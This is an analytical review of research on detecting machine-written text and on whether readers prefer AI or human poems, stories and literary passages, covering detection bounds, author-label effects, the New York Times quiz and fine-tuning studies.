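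Good detectors can also disagree. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labeled machine-written. GPTZero labeled 108 of them human-written. One of the two programs was wrong about each of those 108 articles, but the researchers couldn't tell which because the true authorship was unknown.

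False positives matter to people whose work editors and clients now check. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience whose prospective client wrote that several detectors had flagged her sample. She said she had written all of it herself, and had no easy way to prove it. Even a detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag 100 of every million human texts. Critics have raised the same problem in disputes over literary prizes, where people cite a detector's general accuracy as if it settled whether one story was machine-written.

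### The mathematical limit on detection

In 2023 there was a credible argument that detection would soon stop working. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector, human or software, can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the machine's texts and people's. For every possible text, there is a difference between the probability that the machine writes it and the probability that a person does. TV is half the sum of the sizes of these differences. It is 0 if the two sources are identical, and 1 if no text could come from both.

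A detector in effect divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it doesn't. However it divides them, its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine texts. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts.

Most detectors produce a score, and the user decides how high it must be before a text counts as machine-written. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance over all these possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The highest possible true positive rate at any threshold is the false positive rate plus TV, up to a maximum of 1. Adding this up over every false positive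 rate from 0 to 1 gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that catches 90% of machine texts and flags only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The mathematics is sound, but the prediction that detection would get steadily harder also assumes that better models produce text closer to people's and so reduce TV. As evidence, Sadasivan and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language and compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. In both cases, larger models came closer to the original. However, the GPT-2 comparison was very coarse. Because nobody can list every possible text, the researchers sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and recorded only each token's group, which discards nearly everything a reader would notice.

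GPT-2 is also a base model. Post-training optimizes chatbots for goals other than imitating human text, so a better chatbot doesn't necessarily write more like a typical person. In Kendro and colleagues' vocabulary study, the newest models differed most from the human writers.

The limit also lets us infer a minimum TV from a detector's results. If a detector catches 97% of machine texts and flags 0.01% of human ones, TV for those two collections must be about 0.97 or more. The late-2026 results therefore imply that current models are still far from the range where detection fails, at least for whole documents of the kinds in the benchmarks. A developer could change this by training a model to match human text much more closely.

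Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but replied that a judge often has more than one text from the same source, such as all the posts of a social media account, and that small differences then add up. Suppose 60% of a machine's posts and 40% of people's contain some habit of phrasing, and the posts do not differ in any other way. TV is 0.2, and the best possible judge of a single post is right 60% of the time. A judge who sees 25 posts from one account, and guesses that it is a machine's if most of them contain the habit, is right about 85% of the time. With 101 posts, the judge is right about 98% of the time.

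In general, the number of texts required grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources, so halving the distance requires four times as many texts. Unless the two sources are exactly the same, enough text will tell them apart. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that longer texts help for the same reason, and they found that longer texts did help in experiments with several models.

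The simplest version of the calculation assumes that the texts are independent of one another. Sentences in an essay are not, so doubling an essay's length adds less evidence than a second, unrelated essay would. The calculation also assumes that all the text comes from one source. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) recounts that in July 2026 Pangram labelled a 300-word section of one of his essays entirely machine-written and the whole essay, of about 5,000 words, entirely human, both with high confidence. He says he wrote every word, in which case the label for the whole essay was right. But a human essay with one machine-written section could produce the same pair of results, and the label for the whole essay would then be misleading.

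## Readers choosing between machine and human poems and passages

Most people read a poem or a page of a novel and decide whether they like it, without trying to work out who wrote it. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked about both authorship and quality in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Newspapers turned the title into headlines about ChatGPT and Shakespeare, and people still cite the paper as evidence that readers prefer machine writing when they aren't told a machine wrote it.

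### Ten poets and their imitations

Porter and Machery chose ten poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, the satirist Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, Eliot, Plath, Ginsberg and Dorothea Lasky, the only one still alive. They took five fairly short poems by each and avoided the best-known ones. For the imitations they used ChatGPT-3.5, the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) gives the prompt as "Write a short poem in the style of" followed by the poet's name. Porter and Machery kept the first five poems the model produced for each poet, because picking the best five of fifty would have made the result depend on their taste as well as the model's output.

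According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people took part in the detection study. Each read ten poems, five by one named poet and five imitations of that poet, and tried to tell which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time.

In the rating study, 696 other people scored ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality, using seven-point scales. Porter and Machery gave most participants an author label, which affected their scores, but told 230 of them nothing about who had written the poems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed those 230 people's answers in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). When asked how good each poem was, these readers gave the machine poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. Porter and Machery also reported higher ratings for the machine poems across their other measures.

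That gap of more than a point is large, but it comes from only ten poems. The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and the machine poems imitated five other poets, so no reader in this study compared a poet's work with an imitation of it.

### Why 46.6% is not guessing

Guessing at random would average 50%, and so would calling every poem human, since half of them are. Readers who score reliably below that are responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, as did the interrogators who mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in a Turing test. If Porter and Machery's readers had reversed every answer, they would have scored 53.4%. The journalist Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that the study's readers, as a group, could tell that the poems differed in style but misunderstood what the styles indicated.

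Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the below-chance result. With about 16,000 answers, random guessing would rarely miss 50% by even one percentage point. The true margin of error is wider, because each person gave ten answers and everyone judged poems from the same hundred, so the answers are not fully independent. But the 230 people in the rating study who guessed the author after scoring each poem also scored below chance, at 47.3%. They called 61% of the machine poems human, compared with 55% of the human poems.

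The effect is still small. The 46.6% average is what readers would score if they guessed at random on 93% of the poems and got the other 7% wrong. Porter and Machery thought that participants were partly answering at random. Their result therefore supports calling the poems "hard to distinguish" but not "indistinguishable".

Davis found the poems easy to tell apart by their form. His rule labels a poem machine-made if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It correctly classified 88% of the machine poems and 88% of the human ones. Davis wrote the rule after reading the collection, which inflates those figures, but it also correctly labelled as human 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology published in 1987. ChatGPT's five imitations of Whitman all rhyme, although Whitman is famous for unrhymed verse. All five imitations of Eliot contain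 the word "city" or "cityscape".

A few of the machine poems contained human writing. One "Chaucer" imitation was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one "Dickinson" imitation began with a whole stanza by Dickinson, so readers who called either poem human were at least partly right.

### Ease, liking and the guess about the author

Porter and Machery argue that people who seldom read poetry prefer the machine's poems because they find them easier to follow than the human ones. These readers also expect a machine to write badly, so they take liking a poem as a sign that a person wrote it. When a poem baffles them, they suspect that a program strung the words together. Comments from the study support at least part of this explanation. Readers wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about machine ones.

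Chen and colleagues measured how strongly readers' liking for a poem was linked to guessing that a human wrote it. After allowing for how often each reader guessed "human" and how human each poem seemed to readers in general, they found that each extra point a reader gave a poem went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of calling it human. The figure was almost the same for machine and human poems. This link is strong enough to account for the score below 50%. The machine poems were rated 1.12 points higher, which at that rate would make readers call them human about 13 percentage points more often than the human poems. The actual difference was about six. So readers who liked a human poem and a machine poem equally may have been slightly more likely to guess right than wrong, with the greater appeal of the machine poems bringing the overall score below 50%. This is a rough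 calculation on ten poems, and it assumes that the rate found within each poem also holds between poems.

Readers' guesses about who wrote a text are linked to how they rate it, but the link doesn't show which judgement came first. Read thinks Porter and Machery have the order backwards, and that readers first decide from the style who wrote a text, then prefer the one they believe to be human because people generally want to prefer human writing. The Luddite, a blog critical of the technology industry, suggests that neither judgement causes the other, because readers in a hurry ask only whether they understood the poem and use that to answer both questions.

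Some evidence on the order comes from an online test, also analysed by Chen and colleagues, in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated, and then named a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite. The gap was largest, at 25 points, among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, as Read's account would predict. But it was still 17 points among those with the highest opinion, so dislike of machines can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues conclude that settling the order would take an experiment that changes people's enjoyment without changing the work.

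The disagreement affects how to interpret readers' preferences. If Read is right, readers choose the smoother text partly because they guess wrongly who wrote it, and their preference could change as they learn what machine prose looks like.

### Objections and later experiments

Critics have mostly attacked the choice of poems and readers. In Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death*, the poet Jen Benka objects that all ten poets are white and that seven were born in the 19th century or earlier. She also points out that Porter and Machery took the poems from a website whose anonymous owners don't guarantee its accuracy. Davis thinks Longfellow, Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker, who are easier to enjoy at first sight, might have done better against the machine. The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people by the task, and The Luddite argues that people paid this way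 will prefer whatever takes the least time to understand.

These objections limit the result to casual readers and rather difficult poems. Porter and Machery largely accept that limit, since their explanation is about non-experts who don't have time for close analysis. About 90% of the detection study's participants read poetry a few times a year or less, but those with more experience did not do measurably better.

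The taste for easy verse is not new. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I.A. Richards described giving his Cambridge students 13 poems without the authors' names. As Davis recounts, they praised a sentimental ballad by an army chaplain and some bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes, but were cool about John Donne and rude about Gerard Manley Hopkins, even though they were not crowd workers in a hurry. Readers who don't know who wrote the poems may well pass over difficult ones, whether or not a machine wrote the alternative.

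In later experiments with other poems, readers have scored both below and at chance. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 judges who knew something about English poetry and AI writing called 45% of the machine poems and 57.5% of the human ones machine-made. This is the same reversal, but from only 320 judgements, and a gap this wide would occur by luck about 6% of the time. For *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers ran a workshop to develop a machine poet under the invented name Naomi Efron. They then showed six poems each to 50 humanities students and graduates, who called 54% of the human poems and 52% of the machine ones human. Each figure is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell the poems apart or a modest tendency to get them backwards. *The author is dead, but what if they never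 lived?* (2025), a paper on Czech poetry, describes an experiment with Japanese haiku in which readers rated machine haiku with human intervention the most beautiful.

### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of *The New York Times* published an online quiz, "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?" It had five pairs of short passages, each with one by a well-known author and one by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Readers had to choose the passage they liked better in each pair, regardless of who they thought had written it.

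In *AI or Humans?*, the blogger mleddy (2026) quotes the newspaper's explanation that it had asked the AI, Claude, to choose "an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version in its own voice. Claude therefore chose the human passages its writing was compared with, and could read each one before writing its version. Its versions are new passages on related themes, not imitations or paraphrases.

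*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces all five pairs and the results that its author saw.

| Human passage | Subject of Claude's passage | Readers choosing Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian*: a judge declares that war endures | A boy asks why a church has no roof | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea*: magic upsets the world's balance | Healers teach that every cure has a cost | 49% |
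| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World*: science as a source of spirituality | Human bodies contain matter from dying stars | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall*: concealment gives a man power | A man writes letters with several meanings | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish": a battered fish does not fight | Two people find and bury an owl | 48% |

The most often repeated figure is higher. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, more than 86,000 people took the quiz and 54% of the preferences were for Claude. Both figures can be accurate, because the newspaper kept updating the totals. *I might not be human, after all* (2026), a blog post from the day after the launch, gives shares for Claude between 48% and 69%, which average about 58%, compared with about 51% in the table. The people who rushed to take the quiz evidently differed from those who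 took it at other times.

Claude's overall lead in the table depends on the Sagan pair. Without it, Claude's average falls to 48%. Even the LessWrong post, which strongly favours the human writers, calls the Sagan passage the least impressive of the five.

The percentages for these five pairs describe the 86,000 readers who took part very precisely. But those readers chose to take a quiz about AI in a particular newspaper, so they don't represent the public, and adding more of them wouldn't fix that. The quiz also had few passages. Even if the five pairs in the table were a random sample of possible contests between Claude and good authors, the average of 51% would be uncertain by about ten points either way, and in fact a model selected them. The quiz supports the modest conclusion that many *Times* readers like a polished paragraph by Claude about as much as one from a famous book.

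Some votes also reflected guesses about which passage was the machine's. Wageman, in *AI and beauty*, describes liking the passage about the church better, guessing that it was Claude's, and voting for McCarthy anyway. She had taught English for eight years and spent the rest of the quiz trying to spot the machine, despite the instructions. The quiz encouraged this. According to a comment under the LessWrong post, readers who chose the human passages were told that they were either attuned to great writing or "a lucky guesser", which treats a preference as a guess about authorship. Wageman's guess moved a vote from Claude to McCarthy. A reader who took McCarthy's odd syntax for a machine's mistake would have done the reverse, and the totals do not show how often either happened.

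### Enjoyment and the short extract

There is still a good case for taking the votes seriously. Authors write novels and poems for readers, and if people enjoy the machine's paragraph more, it has succeeded at something writers try to do. A reader who doesn't know the author can go only by the words. Names distort judgement, as Richards's students showed when they dismissed poets they would have been expected to admire. Anyone who says the readers chose wrongly has to explain what they missed and why they should care. Even Davis, who considers Whitman's poem incomparably better than the cheerful, shallow imitation, grants that preferring the imitation may be perfectly reasonable. Wageman was a careful reader who could say exactly what she liked about Claude's church passage: its plain style, and the way the grandfather's answer and the last sentence both string things together with "and".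 She found McCarthy's sentences hard to follow.

Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, replies that nobody goes to a bookshop to buy a paragraph. A novelist has to keep track of characters over many scenes, give them consistent motives and make a plot turn believable. None of this can appear in a few sentences, so readers taking the quiz couldn't judge it. Mauk also suspects that clarity and simple rhetorical devices matter more in an isolated paragraph than in one from a longer work. He doubts that AI can write a coherent story without a person guiding it, but admits that he hasn't tried enough to know, and the quiz provides no evidence either way.

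The format also put the human authors at a disadvantage. Claude wrote each passage to stand alone, while the *Times* cut McCarthy's from the middle of a scene. A reader of the novel already knows the judge and his way of speaking, but in the quiz, "As well ask men what they think of stone" appears without that context and looks like an error. In its closing text, the newspaper called the line clunky and blamed McCarthy's aversion to punctuation. Persico-Shammas (2026), in *LLM Creative Writing*, points out that the missing element is a word, "might", and that McCarthy left it out because the judge talks that way.

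Readers need less text to recognise an argument than a voice, and the LessWrong post finds argument even in these fragments. In Mantel's passage, each sentence gives a reason for the one before: concealment brings power, because people fill the gap with their own fears. Claude's passage about letters makes a series of impressive assertions ("Ambiguity was not weakness. It was survival.") that do little to support one another. Readers preferred Mantel's passage by 56% to 44%, so some of them may have noticed the difference. One commenter disagreed and read Claude's passage as a clever demonstration of its own point about hidden meanings.

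Another commenter noticed that the human authors all sounded different, while Claude sounded much the same throughout. Readers who judge one pair at a time have little reason to choose against Claude for that sameness.

The objection to extracts is convincing for the quiz but doesn't apply to Porter and Machery's study, where people read whole poems and still rated the machine's higher. Critics and defenders of that study disagree about which readers and which poems should count, and trained writers and general readers can judge differently. Longer texts would answer Mauk but not Wageman, who objects to hiding the author at all. She struggled through McCarthy's novel *The Passenger*, often not knowing what was going on, and was glad she had read it. She says she couldn't have finished it if she had believed a machine wrote it, because she would have taken the difficult parts for mistakes.

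## Short stories with true and false author labels

Wageman's objection is about what readers believe about the author. To isolate the effect of that belief, psychologists give some participants a false author label. A test that hides the author can't measure the effect, and if all the labels are true, people who read the machine's text and people who read the human's differ in both the words they read and who they believe wrote them.

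In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. People had written three of the stories, and ChatGPT had written the other three on similar themes. The researchers told half of the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Participants then rated how good the story was and how much it had absorbed them.

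Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher than human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Stories of either kind also scored higher when readers thought a person had written them, and the article puts the overall advantage of a human label at a further 3%. The table converts the quality figures to an index in which a human story labelled as ChatGPT's scores 100. The index assumes that the label had the same effect on both kinds of story, so its numbers illustrate the study's design and are not the study's own averages.

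| | Label: "ChatGPT" | Label: "a person" |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the story** | 100 (false label) | 103 (true label) |
| **ChatGPT wrote the story** | 106 (true label) | 109 (false label) |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the text, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the label. An experiment with only true labels would compare 106 with 103 and find half of the machine's lead. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) opens with the bottom right-hand cell, where readers gave their highest ratings to ChatGPT stories that they believed were human. Those stories had two advantages, ChatGPT's text and the human label, so their high ratings were not due to the false label alone.

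Another 905 people read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and tried to pick the human author. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Sears and Weisberg describe this as no better than chance, which is true, but 40% is worse than chance. If the 905 people were split about evenly between the experiments, guessing would produce a score that low less than once in ten thousand attempts. Readers in that experiment evidently noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as Porter and Machery's readers had done with poems. People who said they knew AI well did better than others, while those who said they knew literature well did not.

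### What six stories can support

The study had about 280 readers per story but, like the *Times* quiz, very few texts, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's stories in general. If ChatGPT and human authors wrote equally appealing stories on average, and luck decided which was better on each theme, ChatGPT would still win on all three themes one time in eight.

Results also depend on which human texts are chosen. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* compared ten pairs of human and machine survey answers. Readers rated the machine's answer higher in three pairs, where the human answers had typos and unfinished sentences, and the human's higher in one. They saw no difference in the other six. A researcher who picked three of the ten pairs at random would have had a 29% chance of missing all three that favoured the machine.

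In experiments with other stories, readers have found the human ones more absorbing. Appel, Malecki and colleagues wrote 100 prompts and collected two stories for each, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. Their 380 readers, who didn't know who had written each story, found the two kinds equally entertaining and novel but were less absorbed in ChatGPT's, apparently because it used fewer personal pronouns. In Down To Earth, Chu and Liu describe experiments from 2024 in which more than 2,000 people generally found human stories more absorbing. Sears and Weisberg's results may differ because ChatGPT has improved since then, or because they chose less gripping human stories. They used only three stories of each kind, which is too few to tell.

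The label effect is smaller than the text effect, but the evidence for it is stronger. Each of the six stories appeared under both labels, so differences in quality between the stories cancel out when the labels are compared.

Sears and Weisberg suggest that readers liked ChatGPT's stories because machine prose is easier to process. Porter and Machery explained the taste for machine poems the same way. Cameron Jones, a psychologist quoted in Il Foglio, suggests that models learn to be a sort of average, inoffensive person who appeals to nearly everyone. These explanations are separate, because prose can be easy to follow and still offend people, but comparing six finished stories isn't enough to distinguish between them.

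A better test would keep the plot and change the prose, which is close to what University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* describes. ChatGPT wrote a 1,000-word story, and the researchers made a second version with the same storyline and added metaphors, similes and vivid imagery. Readers enjoyed the two equally. If plain prose were the attraction, readers should have preferred the plain version. However, this was one story, and the imagery may have pleased some readers as much as it slowed others down.

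### Attempts to reduce the penalty

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on labels with 27,491 participants, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Most of the texts came from ChatGPT, but *The authenticity penalty* notes that the researchers also used award-winning human stories. Participants believed they were reading the work of an AI tool, a person, or both together. Learning that AI was involved lowered their evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

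The researchers tried to get rid of this penalty. In the first five experiments, they varied the narration (first or third person), the form (poetry or prose), the tone and the characters. In later experiments, they changed the circumstances in which people judged the text, described the AI in more human terms, or presented the work as a collaboration. None of this reliably reduced the penalty. Participants regarded the AI-labelled work as less authentic, and the researchers think this is why they enjoyed it less.

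The 6.2% is not directly comparable with the 3% from the six stories, because a percentage change in a rating depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. On a scale of 1 to 7, a fall from 5.00 to 4.69 is 6.2%. If the same seven answers are numbered 0 to 6, the fall is from 4.00 to 3.69, or 7.8%. Both are falls of 0.31 points, about a third of a step on a seven-step scale, so even a very persistent penalty can be modest.

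*Know Your Author* (2026) found no statistically significant differences in readers' ratings of short fiction under a human label, an AI label or no label. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37, respectively. The researchers had expected unlabelled stories to score between the other two, but they scored lowest. However, the test statistics imply only about 250 readers. If the three groups were equal in size, the gap of 0.20 between the human and AI labels is uncertain by about 0.43 either way. A 6.2% penalty for the AI label would be a gap of about 0.29, well inside that range, so the result doesn't contradict the larger project. The researchers would have needed nearly 400 readers for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

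The study's age is a bigger concern than its size. Raj, Berg and Seamans collected their data between March 2023 and June 2024, when chatbots were still new to many people. They leave open whether the penalty will last as machine writing becomes more common.

### Language models as judges

Author labels can sway language models as well as people. *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, describes an experiment modelled on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book that retells one trivial incident in 99 ways. The researchers showed 556 people and a panel of language models two versions of a text and asked which better captured a particular style. Sometimes they swapped the labels, so that the machine's version appeared to be the human one. Both the people and the models favoured the version labelled as human, and the models'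 bias was 2.5 times as strong as the people's.

In a second study with models of several kinds, the bias was about 26 percentage points, regardless of which model had supposedly written the text. The judges also treated the same feature as a merit under one label and a fault under the other.

The researchers believe the models absorbed a prejudice against machine art from the human writing they were trained on. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A model may also take a label in its instructions as a hint about the answer the user wants, which would produce a strong bias even without any prejudice against machine art. Either way, anyone who uses a language model to score stories should remove the authors' names first.

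### Lower ratings, same spending

Economists prefer to measure what people will give up for something, since giving a rating requires no sacrifice. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI, and asked how much they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* adds that participants earned $3.50 for taking part, and that ChatGPT had written the story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. All participants therefore read the same AI-written text, which was falsely labelled as human-written for half of them.

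Readers who saw the AI label rated the story significantly lower than readers who believed a person had written it. But both groups spent the same amount of time reading it and were willing to pay and work equally for the ending. This held even among the 36% of participants who said they valued human writing more than AI writing.

Readers may sincerely care about human authors even though the experiment detected no difference in spending between the labels. With about 327 readers per label, it could have missed a difference of around 0.15 standard deviations, which is not much smaller than the penalty that *Know Your Author* was too small to detect. The decision was also unusual, because someone in the middle of a story may pay to find out how it ends while thinking poorly of it, and would perhaps never have picked it up in a shop.

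Sales figures come closer to that choice. Holloway, in *News Summary*, mentions a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Buyers were free to choose any book, but nobody assigned the labels at random. Buyers may have avoided the books with signs of AI because they suspected a machine had written them, or because those books were worse or had less publicity.

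### Whether the author should count

Il Foglio concludes from Sears and Weisberg's results that valuing a story more because a person's life and work lie behind it is an "aesthetic prejudice". On this view, a blind test helps readers by removing a distortion from their judgement.

The Princeton experiment is the best evidence for this. How well a paragraph captures a style depends only on the paragraph and the style, so a judge whose answer changes with the author's name has made a mistake. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that in Chu and Liu's experiments, an AI label lowered the ratings of stories even when a person had written them. A writer could therefore lose readers' goodwill just because they wrongly suspect the writer of using a chatbot.

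The charge of prejudice is weaker when readers report how absorbed they were. A reader who says a story absorbed her less because she thought a machine wrote it is describing her experience, not making an error about the story. Hiding the author would change that experience, but it isn't obvious that it would make it more accurate. An author's name can also tell her how to read, as McCarthy's did for Wageman.

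In some kinds of writing, knowing who the author is helps readers judge whether to believe the account. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) quotes a participant who found stories about a local issue more trustworthy "because they were written by parents". A parent's description of a problem at a school assures readers that somebody has had that problem, which an equally moving description from a chatbot does not do.

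Readers' empathy follows a similar pattern. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, people told a story of their own and then read one in response. Those who weren't told who had written the stories empathised more with a new one ChatGPT based on theirs than with a human story from a collection, averaging 4.30 against 3.96. In another group, who knew who had written each story, the averages were 4.02 and 3.93, and the difference was no longer significant. ChatGPT can tailor a story to a person's troubles, but some readers seem to have cared that it hadn't had those troubles itself once they knew it was the author.

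Fiction doesn't claim to be true, so this argument applies to it less directly. Greene (2025) argues more broadly in *If We Let AI Tell Our Stories, We'll Be Lost* that stories are a way for people to know one another, and that machine-made ones will be "one more way for us not to know each other". Earlier work on labels by members of Appel and colleagues' team fits this argument. It found that an AI label reduced readers' absorption in contemporary fiction but had less effect on science fiction. Readers who value an author's experience of the life described would respond this way, since human authors haven't lived the lives that science fiction typically describes. A machine author may also seem less out of place in science fiction.

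If readers mainly missed a human voice, though, presenting a text as a collaboration between a person and an AI should have reduced the penalty, and it didn't reliably do so. Perhaps readers assumed that the AI had done most of the writing. But part of the penalty looks like dislike of the technology, since in Sears and Weisberg's study, people with a better opinion of AI gave higher ratings to the stories labelled as ChatGPT's. Greene may well be right about why authorship matters to someone who follows a novelist for years, but the experiments gave readers a single story from a stranger, with a brief note about who or what had written it.

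Weisberg doesn't think the ratings make human writing pointless. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's summary of her view, people also write to express themselves and to reflect, and they can do both even if readers prefer ChatGPT's story.

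## Trained writers and general readers judging imitations of fifty authors

Most of the readers who preferred machine poems and stories had no training in writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same pairs of passages to general readers and to writers from leading American writing programmes. In the version revised in March 2026, 28 trained writers and 516 general readers with college degrees made 10,920 choices between a human passage and a machine one, without knowing which was which. The trained writers rejected ordinary chatbot prose, while the general readers did not. When the researchers trained a model further on a single author's books, the trained writers stopped rejecting its work.

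### How the researchers obtained the passages

The fifty authors include Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Cormac McCarthy. For each one, the researchers and five doctoral students of English prepared a brief with 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage. Writers had to recreate that passage from the summary, in the author's style and at about the original length, up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human passages. The writers chose which authors to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 a passage. Of the 28 writers, 27 had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree for American creative writers.

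The summaries left little to invent. In the one for Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, the narrator buys a television and video recorder on 11 September 2001, keeps replaying the attacks, and admires a woman who leaps from the North Tower and looks like her lost friend. The study therefore tested how well people and models could word a scene much more than whether they could invent one.

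The researchers produced machine passages in two ways. In the first, they prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, with the same brief the writers received, and each model wrote one passage per author. They then paired each human passage with one machine passage.

The second was **fine-tuning**, further training that changes the model itself. The researchers bought the e-books of 30 living authors, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts, leaving out the passage the model would later imitate. Each of the 30 models wrote one passage, which was compared with all three human passages for that author.

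Readers judged quality and style in separate tasks. For quality, they saw only the two passages and picked the better written one. For style, they also saw the author's original and picked the passage closer to it. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, so general readers made 87% of the 10,920 choices. The trained readers were the writers themselves, though none judged their own work.

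### What an odds ratio of 0.13 means

The paper reports its results as odds ratios, where anything below 1 favours the human writers. For the quality of prompted passages, the odds ratio is 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. The machine won about 27% of the time among trained readers, not the roughly 12% that would follow if 0.13 were the ratio of machine wins to losses.

The odds ratio is the square of the odds that a reader chooses the machine passage, because of how the researchers arranged their data. Each choice enters the analysis as two rows, one for each passage, marked 1 if the reader chose that passage and 0 if not. The odds ratio divides the odds of choosing a machine passage by the odds of choosing a human one. With only two passages to choose from, the second figure is the reciprocal of the first. If the machine wins 74% of the time, its odds are 2.85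 and the human writer's are 0.35, and dividing one by the other gives 8.1. The reported odds ratio for that case is 8.16, and a table in the supplement confirms the 74%. The square root of a reported odds ratio therefore gives the machine's odds, from which the win rate can be calculated.

| Question and readers | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: machine wins | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: machine wins |
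|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, trained readers | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, trained readers | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Style, general readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

Trained readers chose the human passage about two and a half times as often as the prompted machine passage. This is a clear preference, but much weaker than the six- to eight-fold one that Chakrabarty and colleagues describe.

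*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives a third figure for the same experiment, reporting that trained readers preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases. It counts each pair once, according to the majority of its three trained readers, which makes a preference look stronger. If each of three readers independently chooses the human passage 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

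The averages also hide large differences between the models. When judging quality, trained readers chose the prompted passages by GPT-4o and by Gemini 19% of the time each, and Claude's 43% of the time, with a margin of error that includes 50%. They clearly preferred the human writers to GPT-4o and Gemini, but may have had no real preference between the human writers and Claude. The two groups disagreed most about GPT-4o, whose passages general readers chose 62% of the time, more often than those of the other two models. Only the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers to the prompted models, though Mauk writes that both groups did.

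The trained readers' 58% for fine-tuned passages is less certain than the paper's range of 52% to 64% suggests. That range allows for each reader judging many pairs, but not for several readers judging the same pair. Trained readers usually agreed, so second and third opinions on a pair added less evidence than opinions on a new pair would have. A rough allowance for this widens the range to about 49% to 67%. Each machine passage also appeared in three pairs, which widens it further. Trained readers may therefore have had no preference for the fine-tuned passages. The improvement is not in doubt, however, since GPT-4o went from 19% to 58%.

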